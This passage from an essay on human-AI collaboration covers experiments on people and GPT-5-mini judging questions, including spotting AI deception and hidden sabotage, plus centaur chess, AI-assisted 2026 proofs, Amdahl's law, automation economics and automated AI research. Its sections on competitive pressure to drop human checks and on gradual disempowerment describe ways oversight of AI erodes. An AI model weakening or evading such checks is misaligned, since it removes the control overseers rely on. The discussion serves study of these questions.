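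The best rule for choosing between people's answers and the AI's reached 69.3%. The gain of 0.4 points amounts to about four of the 952 questions, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their study was far too small to detect such an effect reliably. Their rules used the AI's answer for at least 93% of questions, so people had little chance to raise or lower the accuracy.

Researchers tested two kinds of help on the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident. One was showing people the AI's two most likely answers, which raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's own 37.7%. Most of the gain came on questions the AI had got right, where people improved by 17.4 points. They improved by 5.3 points on questions it had got wrong, which could be chance.

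Dividing questions into parts raised people's scores by 25 points on questions about long texts but lowered them by almost 42 points on graduate-level science. It made no difference to detecting deception, apparently because GPT-5-mini divided up the topic of the conversation instead of the question about deception. For example, when asked whether the AI in a conversation about gardening was acting suspiciously, it produced smaller questions about gardening.

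People were better at spotting attempts to manipulate someone and behaviour that resembled everyday fraud, while the AI was better at spotting technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine operations. A team could use this difference by giving each partner the cases it was best at. But on the deception tasks, GPT-5-mini's confidence predicted its errors no better than chance, so it could not be used to decide which cases to hand to a person.

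Other ways of giving people AI help may work better. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied on AI more sensibly when they saw the evidence it had found but not its verdict. They also suggest asking for a person's own answer first, though the clinicians in Campagner and colleagues' studies did answer first and still did worse than the stronger AIs. Experts would probably do better than lay people on many of these questions. But to improve on the AI, they would have to be good at the particular questions it gets wrong, and the doctors who worked with GPT-4 were experts too.

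### Longer and more open-ended work

In all of these experiments, someone marks an answer right or wrong, and the person working with the AI has only one or two chances to affect it. Designing a product or writing a report takes many decisions, so the person can choose the problem, reject a bad plan early, and find out something the AI doesn't know and ask it to try again.

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review found some evidence that the kind of task matters. Teams of a person and an AI did worse than the better partner alone by 0.27 standard deviations when choosing from a fixed set of options, but better by 0.19 when creating something, such as a text or an image. The second figure came from only 34 results and could be due to chance, though the difference between the two kinds of task probably wasn't. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work may suit teams because a person can supply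 the main idea and leave routine parts to the AI. In most of the decision experiments, both partners did the whole task and the person then picked an answer.

Only three of the experiments in that review gave people and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. In the newer studies of generative AI, teams with some division of labour performed better, relative to the stronger partner working alone, than other teams did. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the studies also differed in other ways, so the division of labour may not be the cause.

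*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell’Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble. For one day, 791 professionals worked on real, open-ended problems from their own business units, such as finding ideas for new products or packaging. They worked alone or in pairs, with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Expert judges then scored the proposals without knowing how each had been produced.

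Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI did better by 0.24 standard deviations, individuals with AI by 0.37 and pairs with AI by 0.39. Having a human colleague therefore clearly helped people without AI but made almost no difference to people with it. The AI seems to have supplied much of what the colleague would have. Without AI, researchers tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff commercial ones, but with AI both groups' proposals were about equally technical.

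This supports premise 3, that people can add AI to their side. It suggests that AI can ease the burden of knowledge by giving specialists ideas from outside their field. It gives less support to the value of human groups, because one person with AI could do about as well as two. The AI made the proposals more than twice as long, and the judges may have given some credit for length.

The experiment cannot test premise 4, because nobody had GPT-4 produce a proposal alone, which would have shown how much the people were adding. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that the AI mainly improved the ideas people had to choose from, and that human judgement was still useful for choosing among them. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a much more capable system might generate ideas and choose between them without help.

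The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* proposes tests that would fill this gap. They would score people alone, an AI alone and the two together on the same task, and record the human time and computing each result took. Researchers could then calculate how much one more minute of a person's time improves the result. For a single decision past the automation threshold, the extra minute could make the result worse. In a long project, it could help a lot at the start, when someone has to decide what is worth making, and hardly at all once the AI is filling in details. The lab is still preparing its own tests.

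## Chess and mathematics as records of human–AI partnership

Chess players have run a rough version of such tests since the late 1990s. People, programs, and people working with programs have all entered tournaments, and players have kept the moves of almost every game. Mathematicians have a much shorter record of working with AI, most of it from 2026, but it includes some of the hardest discoveries anyone has attempted.

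### From Kasparov to the amateurs of 2005

Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. A year later, in León, Spain, he tried a form of chess he called Advanced Chess, in which both players could consult a chess program, or engine, during play. History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event* records that Kasparov used Fritz 5 and his opponent, Veselin Topalov, ChessBase 7.0. They tied 3–3. Kasparov recalled in The New York Review of Books' *The Chess Master and the Computer* that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but in León the engines cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

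Freestyle chess went further and allowed any mixture of people and engines, in games played over the internet. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won a large freestyle tournament in June 2005. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), they had club-level ratings of 1685 and 1398, used three computers for analysis, and beat teams of strong grandmasters. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine could beat a strong player with a machine if the weak player had a better way of working with it.

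Popular accounts often stop there. As late as 2018, the writer James Bridle wrote that an average player with an average computer could beat the most sophisticated supercomputer. But the grandmasters had engines too, so the amateurs showed that skill in using engines could matter more than skill at chess. They did not show how long people would keep improving on an engine's play, and the results of the next tournament were already less flattering to humans.

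About 150 people took part in the Freestyle chess tournament in April 2006. *Zor-Champ wins Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2006) reported that the winning team relied on Hydra, a program running on special-purpose hardware. Vasik Rajlich, who wrote the engine Rybka, came second with its help, and Rybka playing without him came third. The organisers then planned to give players more time per game, so that people could play "a more constructive role" against the engines.

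### When people stopped adding strength

In 2013, Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, compared the two kinds of play in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*. The paper covers 850 freestyle performances from 2005 to 2008 and about as many by engines alone from the same years, all graded with a newer engine, Stockfish 4. Freestyle teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's choice of move, but their errors were slightly larger on average than the engines' errors.

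In 2014, teams of humans and engines still had a small edge over engines alone. In a tournament called the Freestyle Battle, 30 entrants played each other and could choose each round whether to play as a "centaur" (a person with engines) or let an engine play alone. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reports that after 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs led engines by 53.5 points to 42.5 in the 96 games between them. Centaurs had played more often as White, which moves first, and adjusting for this gives them about 54% of the points. Thirty of the 96 games were against a private engine on unusually powerful computers, and in those each side won four.

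Nickel, who directed the tournament, thought centaurs were better at choosing long-term plans and could compare engines that disagreed. Centaurs also lost time operating the software and sometimes trusted it too much. One player had a winning attack but exchanged queens because several engines rated the position as a draw either way. The winning line sacrificed a rook for an advantage about ten moves later. His opponent had seen the right move in the analysis of another engine, Komodo.

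Some of the errors were mouse slips or wrongly entered moves, which an engine playing alone doesn't make. Molina (2014) listed games with such errors in *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders*. A human-led team still won the event with 20.5 points from 29 games, according to The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014).

By 2017, centaurs (humans playing with engines) had almost no edge over engines alone. A participant in that year's largest freestyle event, who posts on a chess forum as Ozymandias, counted draws in 89% of its games in *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*. Accounts differ on whether an engine called Zor or a centaur finished first. In *$20,000 ICUC*, Ozymandias still thought centaurs played slightly better than engines, but by so little that choosing between them was a matter of style. Thomas Zipproth warned in the same discussion that human mistakes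 would decide the results unless players eliminated them.

Centaurs had kept the job of deciding which engine to trust. Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024) describes how this skill became useful again when engines began to work on quite different principles, but with a program now making the choice. Fast chess, then, passed the automation threshold, above which the AI does better alone, some time after 2014. The human contribution became too small to measure reliably roughly a decade after the amateurs' victory.

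### Correspondence chess

We might expect people to keep contributing for longer in correspondence chess, where they have days to think about a move and the international federation allows engines. The table gives the share of drawn games in selected world championship finals. The figures up to the 32nd final come from the Correspondence Chess League of America (CCLA), and those for the 33rd come from Tani (2025), *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*.

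| Final | Years | Games drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 26% |
| 10th | 1978–1984 | 43% |
| 16th | 1999–2004 | 54% |
| 20th | 2004–2011 | 68% |
| 24th | 2009–2012 | 74% |
| 27th | 2011–2014 | 88% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 93% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 88% |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 93% |

The dip in the draw rate in the 32nd final is mostly due to one player, Steffen Bock, who lost 13 of the 17 decisive games, according to *32nd ICCF WC statistics*. The other players drew 116 of their 120 games against each other.

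The only ten wins in the 33rd final came about because Aleksandr Dronov, a former champion, died during the tournament. His ten opponents shared the title. The next final began in December 2024. By August 2026, 54% of its games had finished, all of them draws, as Tani (2026) noted with regret in the *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*.

Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd final, describes what people used to contribute. In one of his earlier games, engines favoured a line that won a pawn. Edwards saw that the pawn was worthless because his opponent could set up an unbreakable blockade, so he chose a different rook move and reached a winning endgame. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, says the engines could not search far enough ahead to find the answer, but "a hard-working human" could. As late as 2017, he beat the Russian correspondence champion with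 a new twelfth move that he had thought of himself and checked by computer.

He thinks neural-network engines have nearly ended this. One of his two wins in the final came from a clerical error. Still, he denies that the best computers simply prevailed. Edwards (2023), in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*, says that his new ideas and long manoeuvres were "human inspired and directed", and that engines were still weak at long-term planning when the pawns were locked in place. He tried such a plan against Sergey Osipov in the final. By his own count, it took him 37 moves to induce Osipov to advance one pawn one square. He gave the plan up and drew because the next stage would have needed more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a player to claim a draw after 50.

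A run of draws doesn't prove that people contribute nothing. Most experts think that chess is a draw if both sides play well enough, and once engines are near that level, even a good human idea can't change the result. The finals also include no engine playing alone to compare the teams with. But an engine that drew every game would have missed the title only by the points others gained when one opponent died. People have kept pace in quality, in the sense that nobody can beat them, but they needed nearly three years to finish a tournament that engines could finish in days.

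*Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) reports that players now draw about 98% of games in many correspondence tournaments. Nickel has organised a trial of new scoring rules that give three points to the player with more material left in a draw and one point to the other. This may make the tournaments more interesting, but it would do so by changing what counts as winning.

### How much people steered the proofs of 2026

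Mathematics has no such ceiling, because there is always a harder problem. Four pieces of work from 2026 involved very different amounts of human steering.

Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November that he found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, is about the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers, and it limits how much the count of primes can differ from its expected value. In a note published with the proof, Alpöge writes that he had meant to work on the problem since he was a student, and had tried to learn every tool that might be useful.

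The decisive stretch took less than six weeks. On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written manuscripts, and Alpöge recognised one of the arguments as a weak form of the mathematician Sergei Stepanov's method, which works in a simpler setting than the whole numbers. The method uses an auxiliary function that equals zero many times over at the points of interest. The number of times is called its multiplicity, and a higher multiplicity gives a better result. Getting it for whole numbers, however, would take something like differentiating a number, which has no obvious meaning.

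Alpöge combined two ideas from a toy version of the problem and worked out which real setting resembled it. The substitute for multiplicity was a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested using √X lifts for a sum over the numbers up to X, or a thousand lifts for the first million numbers. Alpöge expected this one line to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". He says that from about that point, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He has little mastery of the branch of mathematics that the later steps rely on.

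OpenAI's model and Claude could not have averaged their weights, but an idea passed from the first to the second because OpenAI published it and a person saw how it could be used. The reply to Hinton refers to this kind of pooling.

An attempt on the same problem three months earlier involved almost no steering. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, told Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. According to Anthropic, the model tried 650 ideas, and none worked. After Sumner told it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself and found an improved bound on the zeros, but did not prove the hypothesis.

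OpenAI's October manuscripts involved even less human input. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The 722 manuscripts contain solutions to or progress on 372 of those problems, about 9%. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

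The fourth case concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow could "blow up", with its speed becoming infinite. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to prove that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The same number of hours would take one agent about a century. OpenAI published the result on 8 September. On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof, made with a great deal of help from AI, that the fluid can blow up with no outside force. This result is stronger because the flow has to produce the infinite speed by itself. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, discusses the proof in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026).

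People chose the problem in every one of these cases, though OpenAI chose its 4,000 in bulk. Their role in strategy varied far more. Alpöge supplied the starting analogy for the Riemann hypothesis, while Sumner left every mathematical decision to Claude. Alpöge could also tell which half-finished ideas were worth pursuing, at least until the argument went beyond the mathematics he knew, but Sumner could only say "try again". When the AI works from a single prompt, nobody judges its work until the manuscript is finished.

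Alpöge's involvement may explain part of the difference between an improved bound in August and a full proof in November. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that he had also used Claude to find a counterexample to another famous conjecture in July. His name is therefore on three of the year's best-known results, which is some evidence that the person matters. But the August attempt came before OpenAI's October manuscripts and probably used a different version of Claude. Alpöge also works for the company that makes the model, which may have given him stronger versions and more computing than most mathematicians can get.

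### The dispute over Navier–Stokes

How much people contributed to OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof depends partly on where the method came from. Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted it after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced the model. Live Science and KDnuggets' *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (2026) report both positions, but no public evidence settles the dispute.

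If Buckmaster is right, two people found the strategy and 10,000 agents carried it out, which would make the proof a poor example of AI working alone. If OpenAI is right, its agents independently found a strategy that two leading experts were also pursuing. An intermediate possibility is that OpenAI learned only that good mathematicians expected the method to work. That knowledge alone would help a company decide where to use its computing power. Researchers can also guess from published work that a method is likely to succeed. Alpöge writes that an earlier OpenAI result on a different conjecture convinced him at once that Navier–Stokes "was going to fall".

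He praises the people at OpenAI for their taste in problems. This taste is also a human contribution that a list of agents and hours leaves out.

### Trusting a proof that nobody has read

Claude's written version of the Riemann proof was more than 250,000 pages long. Alpöge thought it would be wrong to make other mathematicians read it, and published only a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

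A Lean proof states a theorem in exact terms and derives it from a few axioms. Every step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a small program called the kernel checks each one. The check does not depend on who wrote the proof or why. However long the proof is, a reader who wants to rely on the theorem therefore has to trust only the kernel, the axioms, and the translation of the theorem into Lean.

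Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, checked all three. The proof has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, and reading it at a line a second for eight hours a day would take more than a year and a half. Instead, as he explains in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), he set out the five main theorems and why they match what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis. He searched the files for hidden assumptions and confirmed that the theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. He then ran every file through the kernel again, and ran the parts that the theorems depend on through a second kernel written independently by other people, and found no errors.

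All this took about a day. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people announce proofs of the hypothesis every year and nearly all are wrong, so experts would normally have been slow even to start reading. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) mentions a human mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, who has a 940-page manuscript on a different possible proof and says it is far from ready. Specialists could spend months checking it. Machine checking does a referee's job at the speed of the AI that wrote the proof. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), only about 45% of OpenAI's October papers came with code for machine checking, so people still have to check the rest themselves.

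For some purposes, it is enough to trust that a proof is correct. Mathematicians have proved many theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and those now hold whether or not anyone reads Claude's proof. But a person who knows only that a proof is correct can't say which of its ideas were essential, or adapt it to another problem.

Two days after the announcement, Rubinstein had a 265-page draft explanation, written with the help of three AI systems. It deduces the hypothesis from one main inequality, and reduces that inequality to thirteen statements that it does not prove outright. Alpöge admits that he published the argument before he had "mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics", and says he intends to understand it and explain it to others. He expects the argument to become far simpler. Within five days there was a version of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times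 shorter than the first, and Rubinstein's checks confirmed it too.

Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, writes that mathematicians are used to being both telescope and astronomer. With AI as the telescope, they can study results they did not produce, as astronomers study stars. They would still have plenty to do, but their understanding would fall behind AI's even as they kept up with which results are true.

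### What carries over from chess

None of these cases can show how much a person adds to the AI. The problems, models and computing all differed. Most of what is known about the human part comes from the people and companies involved, who had reasons to overstate or understate it. Nobody gave the same model the same material and computing both with and without Alpöge, and a fair test would need many such comparisons. The chess evidence also has gaps, but it includes thousands of games played under the same rules.

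Even so, mathematics shares the features of chess that let engines work without people. Its rules are fixed, and a proof checker can determine whether a proof is valid as clearly as checkmate decides a game. This also allows something like self-play, which AlphaGo Zero used to surpass every human at Go. A model can attempt a proof, learn from the checker whether it worked and try again, without waiting for a person. If the comparison holds, people will contribute less and less to proving a given statement, and perhaps sooner than they expect. In the week before Alpöge's announcement, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 2035, according to Mowshowitz.

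The rules of chess define winning, but mathematicians have to choose which statements are worth proving. A proof checker can't make that choice, because it accepts any correct proof, even of a theorem nobody has a use for. Self-play also gives a chess engine an equally strong opponent, while a model that practises mathematics needs a supply of problems at the right level. AI could learn to choose statements well by studying which theorems led to others. But whether a theorem is interesting depends partly on whether mathematicians find it interesting, so they are hard to replace as judges.

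Politics and business have much less in common with chess. Their players can change the rules, and often try to. A company can't repeat the same merger a thousand times to see which terms work best, and the results of a single merger may take ten years to appear and depend on many other things. An AI could practise in a simulation, but only against rivals and voters as its designers imagine them. People also disagree about what counts as success. One party might welcome a pension reform that balances the budget while another sees it as a betrayal, and no checker can settle the disagreement. Some parts of this work resemble chess, such as routing deliveries or writing software that has to pass tests, and AI alone may overtake human–AI teams there as quickly as it did in chess.

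People probably stay useful for longer where results are slow and disputed, because the AI has less to learn from. It is also harder to tell when they have stopped being useful. Chess players could watch their contribution disappear over about a decade of published games. A board of directors that overrules its AI twice a year has no such record, and might make its decisions worse for a long time before anyone could tell.

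## What happens as more of the work is automated

People can keep improving an AI's work and still fall behind an AI working alone, which competes on speed and cost as well as quality. Suppose an AI takes an hour to design a bridge, and an engineer spends another hour checking the design and making it safer. If next year's AI produces the design in a minute, her corrections may be as good as ever, but her hour of checking makes the job take 61 minutes instead of one.

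### The slowest step

In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, pointed out that extra processors speed up only those parts of a program that can run side by side. The other parts soon take up most of the time. Engineers call the resulting formula Amdahl's law. For a human–AI team it is:

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Here h is the share of the original working time that people still need, and s is how many times faster the AI does the rest. For example, a job might take people 100 hours, and an AI might work 100 times as fast. If people still do 10 hours of the work, the AI does the other 90 hours of work in 0.9 hours, so the job takes 10.9 hours, about 9 times as fast as before. If people do only one hour, the job takes just under two hours, about 50 times as fast as before. An AI-only system finishes in one hour.

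| Share of the work left to people | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | AI 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 91 | 500 |
| None | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

If people keep a tenth of the work, their team can never go more than 10 times as fast as people working alone, however good the AI gets. If h is the share of the work people keep and s is how many times as fast as people the AI works, the AI alone is 1 + h(s − 1) times as fast as the team. With h at 10%, the AI alone is 1.9 times as fast as the team when s is 10, 10.9 times when s is 100 and about 101 times when s is 1,000. For the team to take no more than twice as long as the AI alone, people have to keep their share below about 1/s, which means giving up work about as quickly as the AI speeds up.

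The formula assumes that the steps follow one another and that the human steps take as long as they always did. But people can check one part of a project while the AI works on the next, several people can divide the checking, and AI tools can make checking quicker. People also use faster machines to do bigger jobs, a point the computer scientist John Gustafson made about Amdahl's law in 1988. A biologist might still need a day to choose a question, but that day might now lead to several years' worth of experiments instead of a month's.

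The comparison also assumes that an AI-only system can do the human steps. If it does them badly, speed may make up for some of the difference. Suppose a team solves a certain kind of problem 60% of the time and the AI alone solves it 30% of the time, but the AI can make ten attempts while the team makes one. If the attempts are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one succeeds. Attempts by one model tend to fail in similar ways, so the real figure would be lower. The extra attempts are useful only if something can pick out one that worked, as a proof checker can in mathematics. Otherwise somebody has to read all ten answers, and that reading becomes the slowest step.

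### Licklider's interim

J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who became a pioneer of interactive computing, kept a record of his own working hours. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), he reported that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by looking up data, converting figures and plotting graphs. By Amdahl's law, a machine that did all of that instantly would have made him about 6.7 times as fast.

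Licklider wanted people and computers to work in close partnership, but he did not expect the partnership to last. He thought machines would eventually outdo the human brain at most of what people then thought only it could do. Until then, he expected "a fairly long interim" in which people and computers together would make the main intellectual advances. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much problem solving of military importance before 1980. Licklider allowed five years to develop the partnership, which left 15 to use it, and added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

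In most fields, Licklider's interim period of people and computers working together has now lasted 46 years past 1980. In fast chess, it lasted about as long as he allowed, if it began with Kasparov's 1998 experiment in León and ended some time after 2014.

### What the last human step is worth

The economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb take a more hopeful view of bottlenecks in *O-Ring Automation* (2026). They model a job as a series of steps whose qualities are multiplied together to give the value of the product, so one failed step can ruin the whole. The title refers to the rubber seal that failed in the cold in 1986 and caused the space shuttle Challenger to break up. In the model, when a machine takes over some of the steps, the worker has more time for the others and does them better.

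Suppose a product needs four steps, and a worker does each at a quality of 0.8, where 1 is perfect. The product's quality is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.41. Then machines take over three of the steps and do them at 0.99, which raises the product's quality to 0.78. With more time for the last step, the worker improves it from 0.8 to 0.9. Before automation, that improvement would have added 0.05 to the product's quality. Now it adds 0.10, because it is multiplied by the higher quality of the other three steps.

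Gans and Goldfarb conclude that wages can rise while automation is partial. They also think common forecasts of job losses are too high, because those forecasts add up the tasks in a job that a machine could do and ignore how the tasks depend on each other.

But the same multiplication also increases the gain from replacing the worker with a machine. Automating the fourth step, and so raising it from 0.8 to 0.99, adds 0.10 to the product when people do the other three steps and 0.18 when machines do them. The last human step therefore becomes the most valuable one to automate, as well as the most valuable to do well. The effect Gans and Goldfarb describe protects the worker only while no machine can do that step as well as the worker can.

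Both effects are visible at Anthropic, which has automated much of its own work. According to its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's systems in May. People could not review the code as fast as Claude produced it, so human review became a bottleneck, which the essay explains with Amdahl's law. This makes a good human reviewer more valuable to Anthropic, but also a program that can take over the reviewing. Claude now also reviews every proposed change, and when Anthropic tested it on old code, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the company's website.

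### Comparative advantage and wages

A different argument is that people will have useful work even if AI is better at everything. It rests on comparative advantage, David Ricardo's explanation of why two countries gain from trade even when one of them makes every product more cheaply. Suppose that in an hour an AI can write 100 programs or 10 letters, while a person can write one program or one letter. The AI gives up 10 programs for each letter it writes, while the person gives up only one. The two therefore produce the most when the person writes letters, which leaves the AI more time for programs.

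The argument assumes that AI time is scarce, which is still true for some work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that top researchers at OpenAI run up bills of up to $23,000 a day for coding agents. But if anyone could rent the AI in the example for $5 an hour, a letter that takes it six minutes would cost 50 cents, and nobody would pay a person more than that to spend an hour writing one. Comparative advantage guarantees that people have something worth doing, but not that it pays enough to live on.

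The argument also leaves out the time it takes to work together. If the AI spends more than six minutes explaining the letter to the person and correcting the draft, it would be quicker for the AI to write it. Even where comparative advantage works perfectly, the person is useful because they have moved to a different job, and they no longer keep pace with the AI at programming.

In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work and that the supply of computing keeps growing. He calls work "bottleneck" if the economy cannot grow without it and "supplementary" if it can. In his model, the economy eventually automates all the bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people, perhaps including live theatre. Wages approach the cost of the computing that would do the same work, and labour's share of total income approaches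 zero. People need not become poorer than they are today, because a tiny share of an enormous economy can still provide decent wages, but growth would no longer depend on their work.

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh assume less about where automation ends in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They rank tasks by complexity and let machines take over increasingly complex ones. If enough tasks always remain that only people can do, wages may rise forever. If there is a limit to how complex a task people can do, wages collapse when machines reach it. Wages may fall sooner if automation frees workers faster than the economy can build equipment and workplaces for them.

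The disagreement about wages is therefore largely about whether people will run out of tasks that machines can't do, and economists can't settle that with theory. The reply to Hinton also depends on human work remaining essential, which wages don't measure. In Restrepo's model, people could earn a comfortable living from work that the economy doesn't depend on while machines did the science, ran the power stations and defended the country.

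### Competition between organisations

These models describe what an economy would gain from people. A person's place in a team also depends on whether organisations that keep people can survive competition from those that don't.

The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that people mostly can't keep AI limited to giving advice. A tool AI gives information or advice and leaves the decision to a person, while an agent AI acts by itself. Some people had proposed building only tools because they seemed safer. Gwern answered that agents would be more useful, since they need not wait for approval. They would also become more intelligent, because they could choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how to use their computing time. A company that only let its AI give advice would lose business to one that let its AI act.

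Stock trading shows how this works when speed is decisive. A price difference may last for a few thousandths of a second, so a firm whose staff approved every trade would miss it. Trading firms instead let programs buy and sell, while staff set limits in advance and watch for trouble. This avoids slowing each trade but gives staff less control than approving each one would. In August 2012, faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in roughly 45 minutes before staff stopped it, and the firm needed a rescue. Firms can therefore also lose out to competitors by checking too little, although Knight's rivals responded by improving their software controls and did not go back to approving trades by hand.

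Jan Kulveit and colleagues extended the argument from companies to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Companies serve people partly because they need workers and customers, and governments do so partly because they need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does more of this work, institutions lose a reason to attend to what people want, even if no AI tries to seize power. The changes also reinforce each other. Automated companies can spend their profits lobbying against laws that require human workers, and a government that depends on those companies for revenue has a reason to agree.

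The competition argument is strongest where people are the only slow part of the work. If a drug company's scientists take a month to choose a compound and the trials then take six years, a rival that chose instantly would finish only 1.4% sooner. A slightly better choice of compound would be well worth the extra month. But in software, trading and AI research, the human step can easily be the longest one left.

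Competitive pressure to drop a step is also weaker when every competitor has to keep it. A law can require this, and so can an agreement if the parties can detect cheating. Anthropic says in its essay that it would expect to slow or pause development if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It thinks a pause by one company alone would mostly change which company was in front, and it points out that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

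### How much AI research machines now do

AI research is the best place to watch this happen because nearly all of the work is on computers, much of it has clear measures of success, and the companies doing it are in a race. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), including Hinton, Korinek and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, reports that AI did 1% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. Anthropic measured this itself, using one of the indicators it proposes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In an earlier Anthropic survey, most employees said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work.

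OpenAI estimates how often its agents finish research tasks without help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work, with rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

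Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of how much these shares would speed up the work. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, all of it would get done 1.35 times as fast. At 46%, it would get done 1.85 times as fast. If an agent fails more than half the time, someone also has to find out which tasks it failed at, and the formula doesn't count that work. But AI also speeds up much of the work that people still do. In a March poll of 130 of Anthropic's research staff, the median estimate was that they produced four times as much with the company's best model as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

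Research speeds up less than researchers do, because it also needs computing power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that staff would have to work about five times as fast for AI progress to double.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the overall effect at Anthropic by examining the company's internal data for about 11 weeks. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. The estimate is highly uncertain, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders have to take much of this on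 trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR also tracks a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. According to Anthropic's essay, the horizon of the company's models on software tasks rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later and 12 hours a year after that. Across the leading models, it has been doubling roughly every four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were still improving fast and becoming harder to measure. A longer horizon lets people hand over a whole project at once,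 so they give fewer instructions and make fewer checks along the way.

Automation moves the bottleneck in other fields too. Anthropic reports in its essay that one of its models found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in a few weeks, and that the slow step in cyber defence is now patching them. In laboratory science, the bottleneck is likely to move from having ideas to testing them, because having more ideas doesn't increase the number of experiments a laboratory can run.

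### A loop with people in it

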